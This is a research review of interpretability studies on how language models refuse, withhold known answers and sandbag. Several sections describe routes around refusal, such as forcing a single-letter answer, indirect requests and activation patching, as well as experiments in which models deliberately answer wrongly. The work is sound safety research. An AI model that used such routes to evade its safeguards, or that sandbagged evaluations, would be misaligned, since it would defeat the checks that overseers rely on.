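Joad and colleagues then broke the directions down into features. Some features were active in many kinds of refusal, while others, such as those linked to replies like "I don't understand", were active in only one or a few. Weighted combinations of refusal features closely reproduced the original directions, with similarities typically between 0.85 and 0.97. The 11 directions therefore seem to be different mixtures of a partly shared set of features.

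These features may reflect the wording of the coming refusal as well as the reason for it, because Joad and colleagues read them just before the reply. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), one feature in the refusal direction promotes the opening word "As". It was active in every refusal, but also in 49 per cent of wrong answers. It was the only feature in the direction that the researchers tested by intervention, so the evidence for the others' roles is correlational.

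### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

A model could represent a request as harmful and then use that representation to produce a refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested this order by dividing the relevant features into harm features and refusal features. Suppressing the harm features weakened the refusal features, which suggests that the harm features help activate them. Suppressing the refusal features had a stronger effect on refusal and reduced the influence of the earlier harm features.

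Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models also encode harmfulness and refusal at different token positions. They had noticed that chat models refuse harmful requests much less often without the marker tokens that the chat template puts after the request, so they compared the vectors at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, including the markers.

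Models usually refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, so separating harmfulness from refusal requires prompts on which a model does the opposite. At the last token of the request, the model's vectors grouped by whether the prompt was harmful, even when the model answered a harmful prompt or refused a harmless one. At the last token of the full prompt, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

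The second result is partly inevitable. The model computes the first word of its reply from the vector at the last token, so by the final layers that vector must differ depending on whether the reply opens with a word such as "Sorry" or with an ordinary answer. The grouping at the end of the request is more surprising, because there the model distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts even when its reply doesn't reflect the difference.

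Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last token of the prompt. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction to a harmless request could make the model refuse, so the researchers needed a test where their effects would differ. They added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No".

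For a request to make a cake, the model normally replied "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", as though the model now classified the request as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the reply at "No". For a harmful request, the model normally replied "Certainly", and Zhao and colleagues could change this to "No" by either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction.

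A reader of the online summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" to a question is different from refusing to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that their refusal direction mostly makes the model produce words associated with refusal, and that what those words mean depends on the context. This weakens the idea that the direction represents a decision to decline, and suggests it may be closer to a tendency to begin responses with certain words.

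The effect of the harmfulness direction also varies by model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a similar test in which the direction reversed 33 per cent of replies from Qwen2.5-14B. It seemed to reverse 23 per cent of replies from Llama-3.1-8B, but it reversed none in a repeat test where the change was the same size as those made with random directions.

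The harmfulness representation does not depend on refusal training. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) used a linear direction to separate harmful from harmless requests in 12 models, including base models and models whose developers had removed refusal. Like the probes for withheld answers, this result shows that the information is available, but not how the model uses it.

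Zhao and colleagues found that some prompts that overcome refusal weaken the refusal signal but leave much of the harmfulness signal in place. They used the remaining signal as a detector. In Qwen2, it was 75 per cent accurate on one group of these prompts, which relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. *HARC* (2026) fine-tunes models to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions, so that a model that recognises harm is more likely to refuse.

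These findings apply more directly to dangerous information than to a harmless fact like the capital of Texas. They also don't show how the harmfulness signal responds when a dangerous subject never appears in the prompt and the model has to infer it. By the last token of the request, the model has access to all the words it needs for the inference, but it may not have combined them yet.

### What the refusal signal depends on

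Reblitz-Richardson studied which of a model's information affects refusal, concentrating on its representation of right and wrong. "What the model knows" in the paper's title therefore refers to moral judgement, not to facts such as state capitals. The study used OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before answering.

Reblitz-Richardson compared the models' activations on moral and neutral text from three datasets. The three resulting directions define what the paper calls a moral subspace. In OLMo, whose developers publish versions from throughout training, this subspace had almost reached its pretrained form early in pretraining. Fine-tuning rotated it by about 40 degrees, and later stages left it nearly unchanged. The refusal direction had only a weak precursor in the base model (cosine similarity 0.155), so refusal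 in this model comes largely from training after pretraining.

Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal direction with one for approving or disapproving of an action at the marker token just before the reply. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.10 in OLMo, 0.08 in Llama and 0.32 in Qwen. The vectors at this token vary along relatively few dimensions, so unrelated directions could easily have similarities of up to about 0.4 or 0.5. None of these models therefore shows a clear link between the two directions, but refusal could still depend on moral information represented at other tokens.

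The interchange test examined this with activation patching in OLMo. Reblitz-Richardson used 42 pairs of closely matched requests, one harmful and one harmless, and copied activations from one request in each pair to the other. A full patch copied everything at the chosen site, while a restricted patch copied only the part along k directions in the moral representation. The score is

R(k) = (change caused by the restricted patch) / (change caused by the full patch)

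Reblitz-Richardson calculated it once for movement along the refusal direction and once for movement along the judgement direction.

| Number of moral directions copied | Effect on refusal | Effect on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Copying more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. About 76 per cent of the full effect on refusal came from outside the 16 moral directions. A single harm direction reproduced 33 per cent of the full effect, more than all 16 moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on a narrow harm signal and makes little use of the model's wider moral knowledge.

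The harm signal cannot fully explain the effect on refusal, because about two-thirds of the effect remained after accounting for it. The contrast with judgement is also uncertain. The paper's estimate of the difference is 0.21, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The outcome was also an internal measurement rather than an actual refusal. OLMo refused only about 17 per cent of the most harmful requests in a separate test, so it is poorly suited to studying refusal.

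Refusal in Llama, by contrast, seems to depend on moral information more broadly. At layer 12, patching the moral directions reproduced 85 per cent of the full effect on refusal and 79 per cent of the effect on judgement, while patching the harm direction alone reproduced 59 per cent of the effect on refusal. Removing Llama's refusal direction also reduced its accuracy on moral judgements from 75 to 60 per cent, whereas OLMo's accuracy barely changed. Qwen fell between the two, but with only 19 pairs Reblitz-Richardson could not tell which it resembled more.

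For GPT-OSS, the evidence consists of similarities between directions, which depend heavily on the token position where each direction is computed. The harm direction at the end of the request had a similarity of only 0.16 with the refusal direction at a later token, but 0.977 when Reblitz-Richardson computed both at the end of the request. A similarity that high is almost guaranteed, because the two calculations used overlapping sets of prompts. The change of position may also explain part of the 0.16 result and part of the separation that Zhao and colleagues found, since they too compared directions from different tokens.

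The models also differed in how late the decision to refuse could change. In Llama, copying harmful content into a harmless request increased the refusal signal at layer 16, but copying in harmless content reduced the signal reliably only up to about layer 14. OLMo's signal still responded at layer 16. GPT-OSS's decision could change even later, while it was writing its reasoning. Inserting an argument that a request was harmful made it refuse all seven harmless requests tested, and the opposite argument reversed six of ten refusals, or five when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test. The network's state at the end of the prompt therefore doesn't fully determine whether a model of this kind will refuse.

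If refusal depends on a narrow harm signal, an indirect request could succeed just by not activating it. This explanation would be close to the association hypothesis. But the interchange test changed how harmful the request was, and did not show what happens when a harmless-looking request leads the model to retrieve a dangerous fact.

### Refusal and the answer in the same models

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) measured refusal and answering in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The researchers used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In one condition, the models saw four options and had to reply with a single letter. In the other, the researchers removed the options and asked Llama each question 10 times and Qwen 8 times.

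Llama refused about 10 per cent of the open-ended attempts and Qwen about 1 per cent. In the multiple-choice format, both models almost never refused, even on questions they usually refused in the open-ended format. They answered those questions correctly about as often as they did the questions they never refused. Recognising an answer among four options is easier than recalling it, but the models still had much of the knowledge they refused to state.

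Telling Llama to answer with a letter had more effect on refusal than listing the options did. Epifantsev and colleagues used "I" as a sign of refusal, because 99.5 per cent of Llama's refusals began with that word and only 1.7 per cent of its other replies did. For questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, the probability that the reply began with "I" was still about 0.5 when they listed the options without demanding a letter, but fell to about 0.05 when they added the demand. This is good evidence that the required answer format can prevent a refusal. A multiple-choice question is still a direct request, so the result can be explained without a chain of associations.

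The researchers used the tuned lens at the last token of the prompt to follow the two processes through the layers. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter rose sharply between layers 15 and 18. In the open-ended format, the probability of the refusal token rose more gradually, between layers 11 and 25. In Qwen, these increases occurred between layers 22 and 25 for the correct letter and between layers 16 and 35 for the refusal token.

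Part of this contrast may come from the lens. Epifantsev and colleagues fitted one lens to multiple-choice prompts and another to open-ended ones. The first is therefore biased towards answer letters and may miss a refusal signal that the model later overrides. The letter also appears only after the model has connected the question to one of the options, so the model does not necessarily retrieve the fact in layers 15 to 18.

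The refusal direction provides a separate measurement. Epifantsev and colleagues computed it from a different dataset and compared it with the vectors for the WMDP questions. In Llama, the direction was strongest at layer 11, where they found these cosine similarities:

| Prompt | Similarity to the refusal direction at layer 11 |
|---|---|
| Clearly harmful comparison prompts | about 0.34 |
| Open-ended questions that Llama usually refused | 0.11–0.12 |
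| The same questions in multiple-choice format | 0.035–0.038 |
| Harmless comparison prompts | about 0.03 |

The multiple-choice format reduced the similarity to about a third, close to the level for harmless prompts. But this happened at layer 11, before the letter became readable at layers 15 to 18. The similarity was also measured at a marker right after the user's message, several tokens before the position where the lens found the letter. Information can't travel backwards to that marker, so the choice of letter at the last token cannot have caused the drop. The demand for a letter may instead have weakened the refusal signal directly.

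Epifantsev and colleagues tried to test the competition between answering and refusing by removing attention heads from Llama. They ranked the heads by how strongly each promoted the four answer letters and removed the top ten. For questions that Llama usually refused when open-ended but answered correctly when multiple-choice, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.64 or 0.65, and the probability of the refusal token rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers had little effect.

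The ablated heads lie at roughly layers 24 to 31. By then the letter has been readable for several layers and the refusal token's normal build-up is almost over, so removing these heads cannot show that choosing a letter at layers 15 to 18 stopped a refusal from forming. The heads seem mainly to strengthen a letter the model has already selected.

The rise in the refusal token could even be a simple effect of how a model calculates probabilities. Since all the probabilities must add up to 1, lowering the logits of the letters raises the probability of every other token, even if nothing else in the model changes. Suppose the four letters originally had a combined probability of 0.972 and the refusal token had 0.0075. If ablation lowers all four letter logits equally, so that the correct letter falls from 0.77 to 0.645, the calculation is as follows:

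letters: 0.972 × (0.645 / 0.77) ≈ 0.814

all other tokens: 1 − 0.814 = 0.186, up from 0.028

refusal token: 0.0075 × (0.186 / 0.028) ≈ 0.05

The total of 0.972 is invented, but plausible for a model that nearly always answers with a letter, and it reproduces the observed rise. The random-head control doesn't rule out this explanation because random heads don't promote the letters. A better control would lower the letter logits by the same amount at the output and check whether the refusal token rises just as much. If ablating the original heads raised it more, that would be evidence that those heads also suppress refusal inside the model.

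The results for Qwen were weaker. The similarities to its refusal direction were all close to zero, and the comparison included only 67 refused questions. Ablating the corresponding heads had little effect on the letter, and the refusal token stayed near zero. Epifantsev and colleagues therefore limit their causal claim to Llama. Demanding a letter affected both models' behaviour similarly, so the evidence is stronger for the effect of the answer format than for the proposed mechanism.

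### Withholding a fact and not knowing it

A model may also decline because it doesn't know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares these refusals with safety-based ones, using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model cannot know, another asks for something it should withhold, and two similar prompts ask for things it can safely answer. A set about phone numbers might include requests for an invented person's number and a real person's private number, along with two harmless requests.

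The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, along with a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. They kept only sets for which all six models refused and answered as intended, which made the comparison cleaner but left out borderline cases.

For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues subtracted the average vector for the matched answerable prompts from the average for the refused ones. The two resulting directions were most similar between a quarter and halfway through the models, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. This is higher than most of the similarities Joad and colleagues found, perhaps because matching the prompts removed differences in subject and wording.

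Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto a common direction halfway between the two. This is not additional evidence of overlap, because it follows from the similarities already given. For two directions with cosine similarity c, the projection is always √((1 + c) / 2), so even two directions at right angles would have a projection of 0.71.

Probes showed that the models represent the two kinds of refusal differently, despite the overlap. A probe trained to distinguish safety refusals from answered prompts was 80 to 86 per cent accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

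The component specific to knowledge refusals became prominent only in the final layers. Under the logit lens, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues propose that a model first computes the decision to refuse and then the reason for it.

This account may describe only the last token of the prompt, where Son and colleagues took all their measurements. The model could already have represented the reason at an earlier token, as Zhao and colleagues found for harmfulness. The difference in how well the probes transferred also appeared in the early layers, so some information about the kind of refusal was present long before the final layers.

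In experiments with indirect requests, the refusal direction may also become active when a model fails to connect Dallas with Texas. Researchers therefore can't tell from that direction alone whether the model failed to connect the facts or refused to state the answer.

### Comparing layers and positions

The table collects measurements of recall and refusal. "End of request" means the last token the user wrote, and "end of prompt" means the last token before the reply.

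| Process | Model | Layer | Position | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model no longer needs to process the subject | Llama 3.1 8B | About 5 of 32 | Subject's name | Hochman and colleagues |
| Model no longer needs to process the subject | Qwen3 8B | About 8 of 36 | Subject's name | Hochman and colleagues |
| Bridge entity becomes readable | Llama 3 8B | 8.9 on average | End of the first subject | Biran and colleagues |
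| Bridge entity becomes readable | Llama 3 8B | 4.6 on average | End of the first subject | Liu and colleagues |
| Vectors group by harmfulness | Chat models | – | End of request | Zhao and colleagues |
| Vectors group by refusal | Chat models | – | End of prompt | Zhao and colleagues |
| Refusal direction chosen for removal | Llama 3 8B | 12 | Marker after the request | Joad and colleagues |
| Refusal signal still falls when harm is removed | Llama 3.1 8B | Up to about 14 | Marker before the reply | Reblitz-Richardson |
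| Refusal signal still falls when harm is removed | OLMo 3 7B | 16 | Marker before the reply | Reblitz-Richardson |
| Refusal direction is strongest | Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | Marker after the request | Epifantsev and colleagues |
| Refusal direction is strongest | Qwen3 8B | 16 | End of prompt | Epifantsev and colleagues |
| Refusal token gains probability | Llama 3.1 8B | 11–25 | End of prompt | Epifantsev and colleagues |
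| Refusal token gains probability | Qwen3 8B | 16–35 | End of prompt | Epifantsev and colleagues |
| Answer letter becomes readable | Llama 3.1 8B | 15–18 | End of prompt | Epifantsev and colleagues |
| Answer letter becomes readable | Qwen3 8B | 22–25 | End of prompt | Epifantsev and colleagues |
| Ablated heads promote the letter | Llama 3.1 8B | About 24–31 | End of prompt | Epifantsev and colleagues |
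| Safety and knowledge refusals are most alike | Three model families | 25–50% of the way through | End of prompt | Son and colleagues |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the subject needs little further processing after layer 5, and the refusal direction is strongest at layer 11. This leaves several layers in which a fact retrieved at the subject's name could influence refusal. An indirect request leaves fewer. In the closely related Llama 3 8B, Biran and colleagues first detected information about the bridge entity, the subject the model must infer, moving to the end of the prompt at about layer 10. This is so close to layer 11 that the model may or may not use the inferred subject when it forms a refusal.

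Comparisons between models are less reliable, because layer 16 is halfway through Llama 3.1 8B but only 44 per cent of the way through Qwen3 8B. Converting layers to percentages doesn't solve the problem, because with the same questions and method, the answer letter becomes readable 47 to 56 per cent of the way through Llama and 61 to 69 per cent of the way through Qwen. The methods also measure different things, since a lens shows the layer where a token becomes readable, while patching shows the layers where a change still affects the result. Even with similar methods, the two estimates for the bridge entity in Llama 3 8B differ by more than four layers, so a gap of that size between studies may come only from the questions they used.

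## Causal experiments on withheld answers

Two studies change a model's activations to learn how refusal stops it from giving an answer it knows. Both use two-choice questions that the model can easily answer. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu and colleagues instruct open models to withhold the answer. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tell Claude 3.5 Haiku that the user plans to do harm, and the model starts picking wrong answers.

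### Matched runs that answer and withhold

Liu and colleagues wrote two prompts for each question, both containing the question and two options, A and B. One prompt asks for the letter of the correct option, and the other tells the model to withhold the answer for safety reasons and output only the word "REFUSE". The prompts have the same number of tokens, so every position in the answering run has a counterpart in the withholding run. Most of the experiments use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers.

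The study measures three outcomes separately:

- whether a probe can decode the correct letter from the model's vectors
- whether the correct letter still outscores the wrong one at the last token of the prompt
- whether the generated text contains a refusal, which a list of words such as "refuse", "sorry" and "cannot" detects.

The last two can differ because a model may stop giving the right letter without refusing, for example by giving the wrong letter or nonsense.

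The linear probe that perfectly recovered the withheld letter did equally well on ordinary tasks where the model was free to answer, so its accuracy can't be used to tell the two situations apart. Liu and colleagues also tried a probe on harmful open-ended prompts, 99 per cent of which the model refused. There the probe could only predict which of ten categories of harm a prompt belonged to, which is a property of the request rather than a withheld answer, and it was right about 52 per cent of the time.

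### Patching in both directions

Liu and colleagues copied activations from the answering run into the withholding run to make the model state the answer. Patching only the last token of the prompt, at layers 16 to 26, made the correct letter score higher than the wrong one every time. When they patched layer 22 or 26, the model began every reply with the correct letter, although half of the replies also contained refusal wording.

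To restore the refusal, Liu and colleagues copied activations in the opposite direction. Patching at the last token lowered the readout, the share of questions on which the correct letter outscores the wrong one, from 1.00 to 0.50. They call the difference between this 0.50 and the 1.00 for release a locality gap, and take it as a sign that patching one position can release an answer but can't suppress it again.

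The readout alone doesn't support that conclusion. The withholding run scores 0.50 even without a patch, because it has no overall preference for the correct letter, so a patch that transferred the suppression completely would also give 0.50. On the scale used earlier for Dallas and Oakland, where 1 means a complete transfer, the restoration patch scores (0.50 − 1.00) / (0.50 − 1.00) = 1.

The generated text is better evidence of an asymmetry. Liu and colleagues widened the restoration patch to include earlier tokens, and the table shows the results.

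| Tokens patched | Layer 16: correct answers | Layer 16: refusals | Layer 22: correct answers | Layer 22: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last one | 50% | 0% | 34% | 0% |
| Last two | 17% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Last three | 0% | 84% | 0% | 17% |
| Last four | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Intervening on a single token reduced the model's correct answers, to zero at layer 26, but never made it refuse. Intervening on three tokens at layer 16 produced refusals in 84 per cent of cases. These three tokens belong to the chat template and mark the start of the model's reply, so they are among the positions where Zhao and colleagues found that vectors group according to whether the model refuses.

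Adding a fourth token position to the patch at layer 16 removed every refusal and brought back every correct answer. This is hard to explain, because if refusal only needed support from more positions, another one from the same withholding run should have helped or made no difference. Liu and colleagues treat the result as interference between positions and leave it unexplained. The experiment is good evidence that one position was too few to restore refusal in this model, but it doesn't establish that patching more positions works better in general.

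Liu and colleagues also looked for a single component that carries the effect. With three tokens at layer 16, they separately copied one attention head, the attention output and the MLP output, and none of these changed anything in either direction.

### Where the released answer comes from

The release patch replaces the whole vector at the last token with one from a run that is about to output the correct letter. By layer 22 or 26, that vector may already contain the letter, in which case the patch supplies the answer. The patch's success therefore doesn't show that the withholding run contained the answer and needed only a small edit to output it.

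A fairer test uses an edit that can't carry the answer to any particular question. Liu and colleagues averaged the difference between the two runs over 256 pairs of prompts:

s = average of (x in withholding run − x in answering run)

Since the correct letter varies from pair to pair, the average difference should contain little information about any one answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 4 models, removing it from the withholding run could end the refusals and restore the correct answer every time. This is better evidence that the withholding run contained a usable answer. In Mistral 7B, removal also ended the refusals, but only half of the answers were correct, as expected from guessing. Removal had no effect in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

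Adding s to the answering run was a poor way to restore refusal. At layer 16 of Qwen2.5-7B, adding half of s eliminated the correct answers, but the refusal rate reached 84 per cent only when the researchers added twice s.

*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) provides stronger evidence on releasing withheld answers. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers made Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B answer multiple-choice science questions wrongly under certain conditions. Some versions followed an instruction, while others learned to do this through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

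For each layer, Tan and colleagues computed a direction v of length 1 from the average difference between honest and sandbagging runs. They then replaced each vector x in a sandbagging run with

x′ = x + (t − x·v)v

where t is the average honest value along v. The value of t is the same for every question, so it can't contain the answer to any of them. Editing a single layer recovered at least 70 per cent of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 runs, and the median recovery was 96 per cent. The models had therefore kept the answers in a form they could use. Because Tan and colleagues edited every token position, however, the result doesn't show that one position is enough.

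The edit worked best between the layers that produce the sandbagging signal and the layer where the model settles on an answer letter. In one version of Llama 3 8B, the signal grew most at layer 15 and the model settled on a letter around layer 22. Edits at layers 11 to 19 restored the answers, but later edits came after the model had used the signal.

The edit failed in all 15 runs of another kind of model, which Tan and colleagues had trained with circuit breaking. Circuit breaking pushes the internal vectors for withheld questions away from their original values throughout a band of middle layers. How local an edit can be and still release the answer therefore depends on how the developer trained the model to withhold it. Removing a direction can also damage the answer itself, as may have happened when Frank removed a political direction from Qwen3-8B.

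### How far the asymmetry extends

To test whether any strong instruction would produce the same asymmetry as an instruction to refuse, Liu and colleagues told the models to output the wrong letter. Patches at a single position then worked in both directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, they restored both the correct letter and the wrong letter every time. In Llama 3.1 8B, they restored the correct letter in 83 per cent of replies and the wrong letter in all of them, whereas the same kind of patch restored a refusal in only 17 per cent. Liu and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry is specific to refusal, not a general effect of overriding an answer.

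The wrong-letter control does not rule out that the wording of the prompts makes it easier for a patch to release the answer than to restore refusal. The withholding prompt contains the question and both options, which makes releasing the answer easier. The answering prompt never mentions refusal and explicitly asks for A or B, which makes restoring refusal harder. The control doesn't test for this difference because both letters appear in both of its prompts, so neither patching direction is at a disadvantage.

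A closer control would be to instruct the model to output an unrelated word, then try to restore that word in the answering run. Liu and colleagues wrote suitable prompts, with targets such as "PASS" and "SKIP", but they report only the patch that releases the answer. That patch released it every time, so easy release isn't specific to refusal.

Length is a less likely explanation. A letter is a single token and a refusal may take several, but when the models had to answer in full sentences, patching a single position restored the exact wrong-letter sentence every time. It restored the exact correct sentence in only 17 per cent of cases, so the asymmetry ran in the opposite direction.

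Most of the other models resemble Qwen2.5-7B. These are the best results from patching a single position:

| Model | Correct answers after release patch | Refusals after restoration patch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 17% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 100% | 0% |

The two larger Qwen models are exceptions because neither kind of patch changed what they wrote. A release patch could still make the correct letter outscore the wrong one every time, but only at layer 26 in the 14-billion-parameter model and layers 40 to 58 in the 32-billion-parameter one. Liu and colleagues added those deeper layers in a follow-up and report only the readout there, so patching them might also change the text.

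Another experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and harmful requests for speeches, threads and blog posts. Of 108 pairs, 66 were kept because one run reliably answered and the other reliably refused. Release patches produced usable answers in 64, 62 and 59 per cent of cases at layers 16, 22 and 26, while restoration patches produced refusals in 45, 2 and 0 per cent. The gap between the two directions was much smaller at layer 16 than at the later layers. A larger set of 283 pairs gave a similar pattern, but 253 of them were speeches. Emails and articles are missing because the model didn't refuse them consistently, so these figures can't be used to estimate how common the asymmetry is among ordinary refusals.

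Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, also patched natural refusals, in the 64-layer Qwen3.5-VL-27B. They paired prompts that the model refused with reworded versions that it answered. Copying only the last position from the answered prompt removed the refusal in four or five of seven cases, depending on the layer, while copying the last 22 positions removed it in all seven. Copying the last 22 positions also removed the refusal in all seven of a new set of cases.

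In 13 further cases, Xu and colleagues copied the last 21 positions from a refused prompt into an answered one and restored the refusal in 12. Patches this wide worked in both directions. The samples are small, and such a patch also copies part of the request's meaning. Still, one position isn't always enough to release an answer that a model withholds because of its training, and restoring a refusal isn't always difficult.

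### How attention can miss a known answer

Liu and colleagues show where a change takes effect but don't identify the mechanism that withholds the answer. Goel and colleagues propose one, using a method from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). This method helps explain why an attention head attends to one position more than another, which the graphs for the Dallas question don't.

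Each head gives every earlier position a score. The position that receives information supplies a query, and each position it might draw on supplies a key. If the vectors at both positions are sums of features, the score is also a sum. Leaving out a few correction terms, it is

score = Σ qₐ kᵦ wₐᵦ

where qₐ is the strength of feature a at the receiving position, kᵦ is the strength of feature b at the other position, and wₐᵦ is a fixed number that depends on the head's weights. If wₐᵦ is positive, the two features together attract attention. If it is negative, they repel it. The head then converts its scores into attention weights.

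Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and gave it three years to choose from. A "correct answer" feature was active at 1945, and features for needing a multiple-choice answer were active at the end of the prompt. The interaction between these features made certain attention heads attend to 1945 and pass its letter forward. When the researchers suppressed the "correct answer" feature at 1945 and activated it at another option, the model's choice shifted. They couldn't fully trace how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because the features didn't capture all of the relevant activity.

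Goel and colleagues gave the same model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, 129 questions with two options each. It answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when a statement of harmful intent preceded the question. Anthropic published these results as preliminary.

An accuracy of 48.1 per cent is close to chance. A model that reliably identified the right answer and deliberately chose the other would score close to zero. The base model still answered every question correctly after the statement of harmful intent, so the later training must have introduced the behaviour or brought it out.

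The model probably still represented which option was correct, because the "correct answer" feature was more active on that option in about 93 per cent of cases, although it was weaker overall. The problem arose before the final layers, because the heads that normally select the answer were already failing to attend reliably to the correct option. This is evidence against the explanation that the model selected the correct option and then reversed its choice in the final layers.

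Goel and colleagues trace the model's missed answers to a feature they call "refuse and redirect", which is usually active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. This feature, on the query side, interacts negatively with harm-detection features on the key side. In a typical answer-selection head, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The interaction between "refuse and redirect" and the "correct answer" feature was negligible. The mechanism therefore steers attention away from whatever looks harmful, and the model misses the correct answer when that answer looks harmful enough.

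Suppose a user asks for the capital of Texas after announcing a harmful plan, and the options are Austin and Houston. With invented numbers, one head's scores might look like this:

| Contribution to the score | Austin | Houston |
|---|---|---|
| Needing an answer, with "correct answer" | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| "Refuse and redirect", with harm detection | −2.5 | −0.8 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.3 |

Without the harmful plan, only the first row applies, and Austin gets 82 per cent of the attention that the head divides between the two options. With the plan, Austin's share falls to 45 per cent, so Houston gets slightly more. The "correct answer" feature still clearly identifies Austin, so a probe could find the right answer even though the head passes on the wrong one.

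To test this mechanism, Goel and colleagues steered the "refuse and redirect" feature downwards, which raised accuracy from 48.1 to 93 per cent. Steering it only where it enters the queries of certain middle-layer heads raised accuracy just as much, which is strong evidence that the feature acts through attention. Goel and colleagues don't say whether the remaining errors occur on the same questions where the "correct answer" feature failed.

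The results for harm detection fit the account less well. Strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 per cent, as predicted. Weakening it on the correct option should also have raised accuracy, but didn't do so consistently. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may assess harm with several features over many layers, so suppressing the ones they had identified wasn't enough.

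Attention also seems to matter in larger models. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, told four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters to answer questions wrongly. They then zeroed the output of selected attention heads at the last token of the prompt, which recovered more of the lost accuracy than zeroing random sets of the same size did on average. Zeroing the selected heads lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the models were answering honestly. The experiment doesn't show whether those heads withhold answers the way Goel and colleagues describe.

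### Two kinds of withholding

In both two-choice studies, the model still represents the correct answer when it fails to give it. Goel and colleagues found that attention fails to select that answer, while Liu and colleagues saw no effect from patching attention alone at layer 16. These findings conflict only weakly, because a process that involves attention at several layers could still work after a patch to one of them. The studies also look at different behaviour. Qwen2.5-7B followed an instruction to output a particular word, while Claude 3.5 Haiku gave wrong answers without being told to.

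The steering experiments on Haiku only partly support the idea that releasing withheld answers is easier than restoring refusal. Suppressing one feature at a single layer released most of the answers, whereas changing the harm signal required steering at more and earlier layers. Goel and colleagues don't report adding "refuse and redirect" to a harmless question, which would test restoration directly.

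The multiple-choice format may also have affected the results. Epifantsev and colleagues found that requiring a letter as the answer suppresses refusal, so Haiku might have openly refused if it could have written a normal reply.

### When an indirect request leaves the block inactive

In the mechanism that Goel and colleagues describe, the loss of attention depends on the strength of the "refuse and redirect" feature multiplied by the strength of harm detection on the correct option. If "refuse and redirect" is inactive, harm detection has no effect through this interaction. An indirect request that never activates "refuse and redirect" should therefore let the model select the correct option as usual, even if harm detection is active on that option.

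The model correctly answered all 129 original questions without the stated intent, which already fits this prediction. But these are the same direct questions with a different stated purpose, so the result shows that withholding depends on the purpose and leaves open whether it depends on how the model reaches the fact.

The Dallas question also differs from a multiple-choice question in that it contains no token for "Austin", so there is no option for harm detection to mark and no letter that an attention head could fail to attend to. Biran and colleagues found that in two-hop questions, MLPs at the last position supplied the answer more often than attention did. Blocking attention to an answer would not affect an answer that an MLP produces at that position.

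Attention could still block an earlier step by keeping information about Texas at "Dallas" from reaching the end of the prompt. Goel and colleagues found a hint of such a process when users describe medical symptoms. The model tends to refer these users to a doctor, and a similar negative interaction partly explains why it attends little to the symptoms. Such a mechanism could withhold a chained answer without acting on the answer itself, if the prompt activated "refuse and redirect".

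The experiments by Liu and colleagues provide less evidence about whether an indirect request would work. Their release patch changes a run in which the model has already begun to refuse. An indirect request is a new prompt, which changes the activations at many positions and may never start a refusal. Undoing a refusal at one position therefore doesn't show that a user could easily avoid it with different wording.

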